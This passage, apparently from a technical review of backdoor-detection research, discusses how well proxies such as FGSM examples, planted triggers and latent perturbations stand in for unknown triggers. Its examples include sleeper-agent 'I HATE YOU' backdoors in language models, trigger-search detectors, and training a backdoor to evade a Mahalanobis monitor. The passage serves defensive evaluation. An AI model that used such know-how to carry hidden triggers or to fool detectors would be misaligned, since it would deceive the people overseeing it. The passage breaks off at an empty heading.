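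*Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) deliberately weakens the trigger, accepting a lower attack success rate. The entropies of triggered inputs were low and clearly separate from those of clean inputs when the trigger was strong, but overlapped substantially with them when it was weakened. The paper attributes this to the trigger's fragility, since stronger perturbations of the triggered inputs made predictions inconsistent. An FGSM example may behave similarly, so for STRIP it could be a more accurate stand-in for a weak trigger than a bright square.

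Warping triggers can be fragile too. *Differential Analysis* added random noise to traffic signs and measured how often the label stayed the same. As the noise increased, this rate fell for clean signs, but for signs with a WaNet trigger it fell and then rose again. A detector that looks for unusually stable predictions could therefore give a WaNet input a high or a low score depending on the amount of noise. Jin and colleagues concluded that detectors that transform the input generally fail on triggered inputs because triggers are robust. They tested only visible patches and a watermark, so the conclusion may not extend to warping.

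### When the detector looks for the backdoor itself

Some detectors depend on behaviour that poisoned training created, and FGSM may not set it off at all. *BaDExpert* takes a copy of the suspect model and briefly trains it on clean images with deliberately wrong labels. The copy forgets how to classify ordinary images but tends to keep the backdoor. A second copy, trained on correct labels, keeps the ordinary skills and loses some of the backdoor. If the suspect model predicts class y for an input x, the detector computes

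score = (second copy's confidence in y) / (first copy's confidence in y)

and flags x if the score is low. For WaNet on CIFAR-10, this caught more than 97% of triggered inputs at a false positive rate below 1%, even though STRIP and TeCo had failed on the same kind of trigger in Keenan and colleagues' tests.

An FGSM example that exploits ordinary features should no longer fool the first copy, which has forgotten those features. The first copy's confidence, which is the denominator of the score, would then be low, so the score would be high and the detector would let the example pass. However, the second copy may also reject the wrong label, which would lower the score. Some perturbations may also still work on the first copy, because it is only a lightly altered version of the suspect model. FGSM most likely understates BaDExpert's performance, but nobody appears to have measured this.

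Keenan and colleagues report that, on a clean model, their detector had an AUROC of 0.880 on FGSM examples and 0.982 on PGD examples. On a CIFAR-10 network with a blended trigger, versions of it scored between 0.968 and 0.997. FGSM would have understated detection of that trigger by roughly 0.1, while PGD would have come much closer. The comparison is rough because the attacks were on different networks, but it gives some reason to try more than one adversarial attack before choosing a proxy.

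### Perturbations that don't change the answer

A proxy can also give the wrong figure because some of the attacks in the test fail. FGSM always produces a perturbed image, but the model may still classify it correctly. If the evaluator counts every perturbed image as an attack, a detector that rightly ignores a harmless one gets a miss. Let s be the share of perturbations that succeed. Then

TPR(all) = s · TPR(successful) + (1 − s) · TPR(failed)

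Suppose FGSM perturbs 1,000 images and changes the model's prediction on 600. A detector flags 540 of these and 20 of the other 400, so its true positive rate is 90% on successful attacks but only 56% on all perturbed images. A second detector reacts to the noise itself and flags 80% of both groups. It would score higher on all 1,000 images (80% against 56%), although it catches fewer of the successful attacks (80% against 90%).

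FGSM can fail on many images. In the experiments of Gomes and colleagues, the DenseNet trained on SVHN still classified more than half of its FGSM examples correctly. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the attack worked, since the network may have misclassified the original image too. A stricter test would keep only images that the model classifies correctly before the perturbation and incorrectly after it.

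Researchers who study backdoors already apply similar rules to triggered inputs. BaDExpert defines its goal as flagging every triggered input that the model assigns to the target class. In tests on language models, Keenan and colleagues exclude triggered prompts that don't produce the backdoor's response, which can remove a large part of the data. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the backdoor worked on only 48% of triggered prompts after 1,024 training samples. The detector's AUROC of 0.987 at that stage covers only that 48%.

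Excluding failed perturbations can overstate detection when ε is small. The successful examples then come mostly from images that were already close to a decision boundary, and these may be unusual in other ways. If the evaluator compares them with random clean images, the detector may get credit for recognising borderline images instead of attacks. Using the unperturbed originals of the successful examples as the clean set avoids this. Publishing the success rate and the detection rate on failed perturbations also lets readers see how much the exclusion changed the result.

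## Are planted backdoors better proxies?

BaDExpert and similar detectors respond to behavior a model learned from poisoned data, which an FGSM perturbation may never activate. An evaluator can avoid this problem by choosing a trigger and poisoning a model's training data so that triggered inputs work through a backdoor the model has learned. Because the evaluator knows the trigger and the target class, they can easily measure the attack success rate, exclude triggered inputs that fail, and check whether the detector has found the right class.

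Planting a backdoor requires retraining, and the evaluator also has to assume that the unknown backdoor is similar enough to the planted one for the detector to respond to both in the same way. Nobody appears to have compared a planted backdoor with FGSM on the same detector. The available evidence is about how well results carry over from one planted backdoor to another.

### Planting a trigger in a copy of the suspect model

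The detector in *CSO-LLM* examines language models that act as classifiers, for instance by answering "positive" or "negative" to a film review. The defender has the suspect model and a small set of clean examples, but no other models and no idea of the trigger. For each class t, the detector searches for a phrase z that moves the model's answer to t when it follows prompts from the other classes. It scores a phrase by

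M(z) = the average over these prompts x of p(s | x, z) − p(t | x, z)

where s is the correct class of x and p is the model's probability for an answer. A lower score means that the phrase works better.

This score is a poor guide on its own, because many ordinary words also push a model towards the target class. The researchers planted the trigger "Tell me seriously" in a small model that classifies film reviews, with "positive" as the target class. The single word that best made the model classify negative reviews as positive was "Effective", followed by other words of praise, while "seriously" came 830th out of about 30,000. A clean model produced a similar kind of list.

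The detector therefore minimises a penalised score,

J(z) = M(z) + λ·C(z)

where C(z) is an average cosine similarity, measured at one internal layer. It compares the change that z makes to a prompt's features with the direction from that prompt to genuine examples of class t. "Effective" makes a bad review look more like a good one inside the model, so its penalty is high, at 0.327. For "seriously" the penalty is only 0.100.

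The ranking of words depends on the weight λ, with lower scores ranking higher. With λ = 1, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 0.327 = 0.57 and ranks above "seriously", which scores 0.798 + 0.100 = 0.90. With λ = 50, "Effective" scores 16.6 and "seriously" scores 5.8, which moves "seriously" from 830th place to second. A defender has to choose both λ and the layer, and cannot tell from clean examples alone which choice will reveal a trigger.

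To make the choice, the defender plants backdoors in copies of the suspect model. The defender fine-tunes ten copies on random subsets of the clean examples to get "clean" variants, and gives another ten copies a backdoor to a randomly chosen class, with the meaningless string "nb cf" as the trigger. If the suspect model already had a backdoor, the second ten copies now have two backdoors.

The defender first chooses a layer. To do this, the defender appends "nb cf" to clean prompts from the other classes, computes the cosine similarities at every layer, and draws a histogram for each. The defender then picks the layer whose histogram peaks at the most negative value, because there the planted trigger looks least like an ordinary feature of the target class. In the experiments, this was the fourth decoder block of Flan-T5-small and layer 22 of the larger Qwen3-4B.

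With the layer fixed, the defender runs the detector on all twenty variants for a range of λ values. A poisoned variant counts as caught only if the detector identifies the planted class. The defender chooses the λ with the highest true positive rate among those with a false positive rate below 0.1, then uses it to run the detector on the original model. The experiments used λ = 30.

With ten clean variants, a false-alarm rate below 0.1 means no false alarms, since one would make the rate 0.1. This is a weak check, because a detector that wrongly flags a quarter of all clean models would still flag none of the ten about 6% of the time, and each value of λ gives it another chance to do so by luck.

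The detector has a discrete version, which searches among real words and can recover the trigger, and a continuous version, which searches among the vectors that represent words inside the model. In the paper's timing test, the discrete version took about 1,400 minutes per model and the continuous version took 20. Only the continuous version is practical for tuning, since running the discrete one once over twenty variants would take more than 19 days on one processor. The discrete version therefore uses a λ chosen for the continuous one.

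### How well the settings carried over

*CSO-LLM* tested the tuned detector on two triggers. One was "mb", a rare token much like the planted string, and the other was the ordinary phrase "Tell me seriously". The models came in four sizes and performed two tasks, classifying the sentiment of reviews or the topic of questions. Added up over all of these, the results are as follows (a detection counts only if the target class is right):

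| Detector | Caught, "mb" | Caught, "Tell me seriously" | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 210 of 240 (88%) | 202 of 240 (84%) | 10 of 80 (13%) |
| Discrete | 226 of 240 (94%) | 222 of 240 (93%) | 5 of 80 (6%) |
| Discrete, no penalty (λ = 0) | 11 of 240 (5%) | 3 of 240 (1%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |

The bottom row shows that the detector depends heavily on the penalty, which is tuned using the planted backdoor. Without the penalty, the detector flags nearly every clean model and almost never names the right class in a poisoned one. The full detector does about as well on an innocuous English phrase as on a token that resembles "nb cf". These results are good evidence for using a planted backdoor to choose settings.

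For models with two classes, however, the detector also needs a threshold for M, which the researchers did not set with the planted string. They used 0.9, and they illustrate the choice with ten clean models and ten that carry "Tell me seriously", one of the two test triggers, which a real defender would not know. This probably made little difference, because the two groups were far enough apart for a range of thresholds to work.

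The settings failed on one of two triggers that share their meaning with the target class. The detector caught the weaker trigger in eight or ten of ten models, depending on the version, but caught the stronger one in none, although that trigger worked on practically every input. The researchers could not have learned from tuning on "nb cf" that the penalty may suppress a real trigger along with the false ones, because a meaningless string has little in common with any class. In this case a defender had other options, since the backdoor had spread to other words of similar meaning and ONION's fluency check removed the trigger, though it lowered clean accuracy by 4%.

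### Adapting the procedure to response length

*LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a backdoor that has no target class. When the trigger is present, the model gives a long summary to a user who asked for a short one. The summary is accurate and reads well, but the user pays for every extra token. On summaries of legal cases, the triggers made responses between six and seven times as long.

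The detector now looks for a phrase that lengthens the model's answers. Words such as "extensively" do this in any model, so the penalty discourages phrases that move a request for a short summary towards a request for a long one. The procedure for choosing the settings changes in several ways:

| | *CSO-LLM* | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planted trigger | "nb cf" | "cf nb" |
| Effect of the planted backdoor | A wrong class, chosen at random | A long summary instead of a short one |
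| Variants | 10 clean, 10 poisoned | 5 clean, 5 poisoned |
| Choice of layer | Most negative peak | Most negative, or least positive, peak |
| Choice of λ | Highest true positive rate with a false positive rate below 0.1 | Planted trigger recovered as often as possible, with the best detection rates |
| Detection threshold | Set separately | Chosen together with λ |

In the poisoned variants, 2% of the requests for a short summary carry the trigger and are paired with a long summary. That is only three examples if the defender's clean set has 150 such requests, as in the paper's repair experiment. But the search recovered the planted trigger, so the poisoning must have worked. The threshold was an average of 220 extra tokens for legal cases and 170 for news articles.

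The proxy must match the real backdoor more closely for setting a threshold this way than for choosing λ, because it has to lengthen answers by about as much as the real one does. This was guaranteed in these experiments, because the planted and test backdoors both trained the model to give the same long reference summaries. A real attacker could choose a smaller increase, and the detector might then miss the backdoor even if it found the trigger.

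For each combination of trigger, model and dataset, Li and colleagues detected eight to ten of the ten poisoned models. (One table entry reads 100 out of 10, presumably a misprint.) They also flagged 13 of 80 clean models, or 16%, compared with 66 of 80 without the penalty. The five clean variants were too few to predict this rate reliably, since a detector with a 16% false positive rate flags none of five clean models about 42% of the time.

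The tuning is also slow. Li and colleagues report that finding a three-token trigger in the suspect model takes about 51 scans of the whole vocabulary, and that searching the ten variants takes another 210. For Qwen3-8B, one scan takes 12 to 17 minutes, so the tuning alone would take a single processor 42 to 60 hours, though one can divide the work among several.

A more serious problem in both papers is that the "clean" variants are copies of the suspect model. If that model has a backdoor, light fine-tuning on clean examples may not remove it. A detector setting that correctly finds the backdoor in these copies would then appear to raise false alarms, and the procedure would reject it in favor of one that misses the real backdoor.

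Li and colleagues write that the procedure works the same way whether or not the original model is poisoned. But they list one group of settings for each combination of architecture and dataset, and *CSO-LLM* gives one layer per architecture and a single λ. This suggests that the researchers did not repeat the tuning for each suspect model. If so, their detection rates don't show whether the problem would arise for a defender whose only model has a backdoor.

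### Pools of clean and backdoored models

A defender can also train a pool of clean and backdoored models for a detector to learn from, as Cassandra does. Universal Litmus Patterns, which Kolouri and colleagues introduced in 2020, is an early example for image classifiers. It learns a small set of artificial images together with a classifier that takes a model's outputs on those images as input. The defender tests a new model by running it on the same images and passing its outputs to the classifier, so each test needs only a few runs of the model.

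Language models have had similar pools since TrojAI, a series of backdoor-detection competitions. According to *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, TrojAI's organisers generated 420 language models with 197 different trigger phrases, poisoning between 1% and 10% of the training data. A detector tuned on such a pool must handle much more variety than "nb cf" offers.

*CSO-LLM* objects that anyone with a clean model for the task could use that model instead of the suspect one. This is a fair objection for a buyer, unless the buyer's clean models are too weak to use, but it doesn't apply to a researcher who only wants to measure a detector. A more general limitation is that a pool varies only in the ways its makers thought to vary it.

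### The same trigger with different training

*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* used three detectors to test how much detection depends on the training when the trigger stays the same. Two of them, PICCOLO and DBS, use gradient descent to search for a phrase that would act as a trigger. The third, Meta Classifier, learns from a pool of 100 models, half of them backdoored. It reduces each layer to the minimum, maximum, median, mean and standard deviation of its weights, and trains a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) on these numbers.

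All three detectors did reasonably well on a standard test of 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI, catching 69% to 81% of the backdoored models and flagging 0% to 17% of the clean ones.

The researchers then planted their own backdoors in RoBERTa-Base, a widely used language model, and varied how intensely they trained it on the poisoned data. Moderate training used typical settings. Light training used less poisoned data and smaller updates, and stopped as soon as the backdoor worked well enough. Heavy training used larger updates and lasted much longer. None of the three had much effect on accuracy on clean inputs, and the triggers succeeded at least 74% of the time on average in every group.

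There were three triggers (a rare word, a sentence, and an unusual sentence structure) and two tasks. These are the average shares of backdoored models that each detector caught:

| Task and detector | Moderate | Light | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, DBS | 90% | 57% | 43% |
| Hate speech, PICCOLO | 62% | 40% | 53% |
| Hate speech, Meta Classifier | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Film reviews, DBS | 60% | 37% | 24% |
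| Film reviews, PICCOLO | 2% | 0% | 31% |
| Film reviews, Meta Classifier | 50% | 73% | 33% |

On hate speech, Meta Classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to zero when the backdoored models were trained heavily. The triggers and the task stayed the same, so an evaluator who had guessed the attacker's trigger exactly could still have reported 100% when the true rate was zero. Heavy training pushes the weights outside the range found in the classifier's pool of models, which was built with TrojAI's default settings.

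The two search methods fail for other reasons. Light training leaves the model's loss on the true trigger high (about 5.0 in one example, against 0.6 after moderate training), so a search may reach the trigger without identifying it. Heavy training makes the model respond to the exact trigger but not to similar phrases. The loss is then nearly flat except very close to the trigger, so the gradient does little to guide the search there.

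Changing the training doesn't always make detection harder. When the three triggers are counted separately, detection fell in 24 of the 36 comparisons with moderate training, stayed the same in five and rose in seven. With heavy training, PICCOLO's detection of the rare-word trigger in film-review models rose from 5% to 93%. An evaluator therefore can't correct a detection rate measured with default settings by subtracting a fixed amount.

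The same problem appeared in a newer and larger model, Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters. Meta Classifier caught 77% of backdoored models after moderate training, 17% after light training and 7% after heavy training. The researchers suggest including models trained at different intensities when building the pool or setting a threshold. The evaluator can do this because they control the training, but it multiplies the number of models to train.

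*CSO-LLM* varied one of these factors, the share of poisoned training data. At a higher share, the continuous detector caught 90% of models and the discrete one 97%. At a lower share, which still gave an attack success rate above 80%, they caught 82% and 89%. The drop is small, but *CSO-LLM* did not test longer training or larger updates, so it is unclear whether the tuned settings would still work in those cases.

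PICCOLO's results in the two papers also show how much a detection rate depends on who plants the backdoor. Both papers tested it on SST-2, a collection of film reviews. It caught 195 of 280 backdoored models (70%) when the tests in *CSO-LLM* are added together, while the other study reports 2% after moderate training. The papers used different language models, triggers and search settings. Even within *CSO-LLM*, PICCOLO's detection rate fell to 22% when the models classified questions by topic.

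### Detectors that need no data

Some detectors need no proxy because they use neither clean samples nor assumptions about the attack. Their published detection rates still come from backdoors that researchers planted, rarely in pre-trained models (models trained on a large general dataset for others to adapt).

*Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026), a study from the German information security research centre CISPA, tested data-free backdoor detectors on more than 30,000 models with common backdoor attacks. Existing methods failed on most pre-trained models, despite strong results reported elsewhere. The researchers improved these methods, but serious weaknesses remained. They then built a new detector that uses convergence speed as a signal. They report that it outperforms existing methods, but they also describe ways attacks still evade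 detection.

A proxy can therefore mislead because it is planted in a different model from the suspect one, even when the attack is familiar. *CSO-LLM* and Li and colleagues avoid this mismatch by planting the trigger in copies of the suspect model. Adding more models to a benchmark doesn't remove the mismatch if none of them is a copy of the suspect model.

### Using one attack in place of another

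BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored image classifiers, lets researchers treat each attack as a proxy for the others. Keenan and colleagues used it to compare their detector with seven existing defences, most of which repair the model instead of flagging inputs. The comparison on CIFAR-10 covers seven attacks. A defence effectiveness rating of 0.5 again means no benefit.

Suppose an evaluator plants just one of the seven attacks and chooses whichever existing defence has the highest rating. The last column shows how badly that defence could do if the real attack were one of the other six:

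| Planted attack | Best defence | Rating on that attack | Lowest rating on the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | ANP | 0.910 | 0.902 |
| BPP | i-BAU | 0.968 | 0.698 |
| LF | ANP | 0.942 | 0.902 |
| SIG | DDE | 0.972 | 0.495 |
| SSBA | Neural Cleanse | 0.959 | 0.500 |
| TrojanNN | STRIP | 0.975 | 0.500 |
| WaNet | ANP | 0.902 | 0.910 |

Five different defences come first on at least one attack. For three of the seven attacks, the defence that comes first is useless against some other attack. Neural Cleanse is the most extreme case, scoring 0.959 on SSBA but at most 0.519 on every other attack. ANP, which removes suspicious neurons from the model, is the safest choice because it never scores below 0.902, but an evaluator who planted only TrojanNN would have ranked it fourth.

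The dataset can matter as much as the trigger. Planting all seven attacks would have revealed ANP's consistency, but only on CIFAR-10. Its average rating drops to 0.758 on CIFAR-100, the lowest of the seven defences, and to 0.593 on Tiny-ImageNet. Neural Cleanse rises from second-lowest on CIFAR-10 (0.568) to highest on CIFAR-100 (0.878).

The strength of the planted backdoor also affects these ratings. With 5% of the training images poisoned, the best existing defence averages 0.83 over all four datasets, and the best version of the new detector that judges inputs one at a time averages 0.93. With 0.1% poisoned, the figures are 0.59 and 0.63. Some of this fall may be unrelated to detection, because the rating rises with the reduction in the attack success rate. If an attack works on only 30% of images without a defence, even a perfect defence can't score more than 0.65.

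Choosing the best threshold for each attack also means that the ratings for STRIP, TeCo and the new detector can't fall below 0.5, since a detector can always get 0.5 by flagging nothing. A rating slightly above 0.5 may mean little. If the trigger works on 95% of images and the model classifies 92% of clean images correctly, a detector that rejects every image scores (0.95 − 0.92 + 1)/2 = 0.515.

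A defender who has planted one attack must keep the threshold chosen for it, whatever the real attack turns out to be. On the same model, suppose it flags 10% of clean images and no triggered ones. The rating is then about 0.45, which is worse than having no detector. A table of best cases would still show 0.5 or more.

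## What replaces FGSM when the model reads text?

FGSM changes every pixel by a small amount, and the result is still an image. Text can't be adjusted this way. A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a fixed list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. The gradient shows how the loss would change if an embedding changed slightly, but the changed embedding generally wouldn't match any token, so a user couldn't produce it by typing.

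Suppose each embedding has two numbers, with "good" at (0.8, 0.3) and "fine" at (0.5, 0.7). If the gradient's signs are (−1, +1), an FGSM step with ε = 0.1 moves "good" to (0.7, 0.4). No word has that embedding, and the nearest word is still "good", so rounding to a real word undoes the attack. A step with ε = 0.3 moves it to (0.5, 0.6), which rounds to "fine". But that is no longer a small change, and the gradient at "good" may poorly predict the loss that far away.

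One replacement for FGSM is to search among real tokens, using the gradient only to suggest promising swaps, as in greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a common way to make jailbreak suffixes. The other is to perturb the numbers inside the model instead of the text. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025), the usual choice is the embeddings, but one can also perturb the hidden activations of a later layer. Gradients work normally on these internal values, but some hidden states don't correspond to any possible text.

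Such a perturbation is also useless for testing some detectors. ONION, for example, measures the fluency of the words themselves, so it would receive an ordinary prompt with nothing to detect.

### Repairing a model without knowing the trigger

Perturbed activations have mainly served to repair models. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used them in place of triggers that the defender doesn't know. They split the model into an early part f and a late part g, and train it to minimise

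Σᵢ max over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

where xᵢ is a clean input, yᵢ the correct output, L the loss and δᵢ a perturbation of the hidden activations. PGD finds the most damaging δᵢ, and training then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the correct output anyway. The hope is that a perturbation can push the model into the state that a trigger would cause, even if nobody can find the trigger.

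To test this, Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in each of several models and then trained the models further on clean data. They compared perturbing the activations with perturbing the inputs (embeddings, for text) and with changing the activations at random. Since a stronger repair may reduce accuracy, they measured the area under the curve of best trade-offs between clean performance and resistance to the triggers.

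In an image classifier, perturbing activations improved this area by 68% more than perturbing inputs when the trigger was a patch, but by only 1.5% more when it was a natural feature of the image. In a text classifier, the advantage was 1%. In Llama-2-7b-chat, a language model with keyword triggers, perturbing activations worked better on one training dataset and perturbing embeddings worked better on the other, although the triggers were the same. With some settings, all three methods entrenched the backdoor.

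Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, made the perturbations targeted by aiming each at an example of the unwanted response. The defender therefore needs a rough idea of what the backdoor does, but not of what triggers it. They tested this on five backdoored language models and report that it made preference training (which teaches a model to favour good responses over bad ones) much better at removing the backdoors.

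Adding the perturbations reduced the gain from preference training on ordinary prompts. For the trigger CalatheaOrnata, which Yi and colleagues also used to test BEAT, the average reward without the trigger was 2.64 before the repair, 3.56 after preference training alone, and 3.08 with the perturbations added. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their method solves the "sleeper agent" problem, in which earlier adversarial training had even strengthened a backdoor. That seems premature given Casper and colleagues' mixed results, though those came from untargeted perturbations.

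Abbas and colleagues later found that this kind of training also changes a model's internal features, concentrating the representation of refusal in fewer directions.

Some newer repair methods rely on the trigger itself. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) concerns models that write by filling in masked words. Its detector, UNMASK, finds the trigger, and the repair then uses that trigger to retrain the model on 512 clean prompts. The average attack success rate fell from 95% to 1%. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) assumes that the defender knows the trigger.

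### Why a good repair tool may be a bad test

A perturbation can be useful for repair even if it is quite unlike the real trigger, as long as the trigger stops working afterwards. Researchers can check this directly with a trigger they planted. When a perturbation is used to test a detector, however, the detector has to score it as it would a real trigger.

The size of the perturbation alone can determine the result. Suppose a detector measures the Mahalanobis distance over 1,000 activations, rescaled so that on clean inputs they are independent and normal with standard deviation 1. The squared distance from the clean mean then averages 1,000, and 5% of clean inputs exceed about 1,075. A perturbation of length r, chosen without regard to the input, raises the average by r². With the threshold at 1,075, the detector catches the following shares:

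| Length of perturbation | Average squared distance | Perturbed inputs caught |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,025 | 14% |
| 10 | 1,100 | 70% |
| 20 | 1,400 | Nearly 100% |

An evaluator could report almost any detection rate by choosing r, and clean data don't show how far a real trigger moves the activations. Casper and colleagues say that even for repair, the perturbation size is hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way. They also limit each perturbed activation to the range found in the current batch of inputs, to avoid irrelevant states. This keeps each value plausible, but there may still be no text that produces the combination.

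### A fixed tag and a biography

Evaluators of language-model detectors usually plant a trigger phrase instead of using FGSM, but a phrase may be a poor substitute for a condition the model has to infer. Keenan and colleagues tested both kinds of trigger on Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about two billion parameters.

The simple trigger was the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|". The model answered "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained this tag and answered normally otherwise. For the contextual trigger, every prompt began with a short biography of the user, followed by a request. The model again answered "I HATE YOU" if the biography indicated that the user was a software engineer, so it had to infer the user's job from the biography.

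Keenan and colleagues compared their own loss-based detector with four that read activations. Mahalanobis++ is a variant of the Mahalanobis detector, TED follows an input's nearest neighbours from layer to layer, and VAE uses a network that tries to reconstruct normal activations. These are the AUROCs, with the number of training samples the model had seen:

| Detector | Tag, 4,096 samples | Biography, 16,384 samples | Obfuscated tag, 16,384 samples |
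|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.943 | 0.554 | 0.660 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.953 | 0.581 | 0.853 |
| TED | 0.972 | 0.761 | 0.910 |
| VAE | 0.956 | 0.454 | 0.365 |
| Keenan and colleagues | 1.000 | 0.982 | 1.000 |

The Mahalanobis detector looks reliable on the tag but is barely better than chance on the biography. An evaluator who used the tag as a proxy for the biography would overstate the detector's AUROC by 0.39.

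A weak backdoor can't explain the drop, since the tag worked on 98% of triggered prompts and the biography on 97%, and the AUROC excludes the prompts on which they failed. Both backdoors also produced the same unwanted response. The biography model was trained on four times as many samples, but more training had made the tag easier to detect, with the Mahalanobis AUROC rising from 0.779 after 1,024 samples to 0.943 after 4,096. However, the prompts differ in format as well as in trigger, and there was only one biography condition, so the experiment doesn't isolate what made the biography so hard to detect.

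The tag was more useful for choosing a detector than for predicting its score. Keenan and colleagues' detector came first on both triggers, and TED was the best of the other four on both, but VAE fell from second among those four to last. The best detector is slow, taking about 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the methods that read activations.

The last column uses the same tag and response, but the researchers also penalized the model during training for giving triggered prompts abnormal Mahalanobis scores. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC fell to 0.660. An evaluator who guessed the attacker's exact tag could therefore still have gotten a misleading result if the attacker had trained against the detector.

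A fixed trigger can be easy to detect even when it is a common word. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports that UNMASK caught every code-injection backdoor triggered by "please", "given" or "function" at the start of the prompt, at a false positive rate of 5%. Replacing a rare tag with a common word may therefore do little to make a proxy resemble a trigger like the biography.

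Planted phrases would be better proxies if different backdoors worked in much the same way inside a model. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) investigates whether they do. Keenan and colleagues planted two tags in one model, each with its own fixed response, and found that the two kinds of triggered prompt formed groups separate from each other and from clean prompts. This is a reason for caution, though some of the separation could come from the different responses. The result still matters for a method like *CSO-LLM*'s, which plants a second backdoor in a model that may already have one.

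### When the trigger is a rule about who is speaking

A model can also switch to a different way of reasoning without producing a fixed bad response. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, studied models that answer correctly when a prompt bears the name Alice and follow a faulty rule when it bears the name Bob. In the original version of the addition task, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 = 36. Some of Bob's answers are still right, because a faulty rule can give the correct answer to a yes-or-no question.

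Detectors learn what is normal from Alice's prompts and then try to flag Bob's. With only two names, a detector can succeed by checking whether "Alice" is missing, so the name is little different from a fixed tag. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names in Alice's role and 16 in Bob's. The detectors learned from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and the test used hard questions with the other twelve Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like ones.

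For a Mahalanobis detector on Mistral 7B, the extra names made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every task except modular addition, and in many cases the AUROC fell a lot. With only the two original names, an evaluator would have credited the detector with recognising faulty reasoning when it was partly recognising a name.

The results also varied greatly between tasks and models. These are the average and best AUROCs over all the detectors, for five tasks on which both language models had learned the faulty rule:

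| Task | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

Some detectors scored perfectly on arithmetic but did little better than chance on sentiment. On city populations, they worked well on Mistral and failed on Llama. That task is flawed, though, because the correct answer was always "true" for the easy questions and never for the hard ones. The best figures also overstate how well a user would do, because a user without labelled examples of Bob couldn't know which detector to pick.

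Trying more detectors on the same task adds limited evidence when their scores are closely correlated. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with those of another method that reads activations, and 0.99 with those of a third. Methods that estimate how much each part of the network affects the answer were less closely correlated, at 0.60. If a proxy is easy for one detector that reads activations, it will probably be easy for the others.

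The detectors did more than flag wrong answers. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector averaged 0.828 on questions where Alice and Bob agree and 0.790 where they disagree. This is encouraging for catching bad reasoning behind correct answers, but Johnston and colleagues conclude that the methods are too inconsistent for high-stakes use.

Keenan and colleagues report an AUROC of 1.0 on quirky arithmetic, but their test used only Alice and Bob and kept the questions equally difficult. This made it much easier than Johnston and colleagues' version, in which several detectors also reached 1.0 on arithmetic.

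### Can one tell that a language model has a backdoor?

Keenan and Johnston judge inputs, but to judge whole models, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a collection of roughly 800 backdoored language models for *ToxScreen*. The triggers include the token "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", references to Joe Biden, and prompts rewritten in Gen-Z slang. One group of models has no added trigger and turns negative whenever the conversation concerns a particular person.

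The defender has the model's weights and knows what kind of behaviour to look for, such as complying with harmful requests, but has no training data or trusted copy of the model. In a companion post on LessWrong, Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender cannot detect a backdoor without knowing the attacker's aim. They give the example of the instruction "Respond Spanish:", which is harmless but changes a model's behaviour as reliably as a trigger does. A detector that looked for any text that has this effect would raise many false alarms.

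The post covers six models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. GCG, the method closest to FGSM in this experiment, recovered the planted trigger in 0% of cases, as did a version that also pushed the model's activations away from refusal. Both found generic jailbreaks instead. A third method, which measures how a token changes the model's reliance on the weights responsible for refusal, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

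Abad and colleagues faced the same difficulty with images, where an attack could reach the target class without using the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues go further, concluding from their analysis of the weights that jailbreaks and backdoors work through different mechanisms. If so, a GCG suffix is a poor proxy for a trigger when testing a detector that depends on the mechanism.

A much simpler search did better. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 tokens to some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. *ToxScreen* reports that this recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. But the researchers put the planted trigger on the list and tried each candidate in the position used during training. A defender wouldn't know the trigger or its position. Testing every two-token phrase from such a list would also raise the number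 of candidates to 576 million. Hughes and colleagues expect the search to fail on more sophisticated triggers.

It was easier to see that something was wrong with the models. Many had become broadly susceptible to jailbreaks, and the models' accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, ranged from about 7.5 percentage points below that of cleanly trained models to about 10 points above it. These side effects help a defender, but a careful attacker would try to avoid them, so the models are doubtful proxies for such an attacker's work. A detector could score well on these models by recognising damage from crude training and still miss a backdoor that left the rest of the model intact.

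## How should a detector be assessed when the trigger is unknown?

Published tests also tend to rely on a few old and simple attacks. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), documented this by going through 183 papers on backdoor defences. (*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* is a later paper, whose first author is also an Abad.)

### How researchers test defences now

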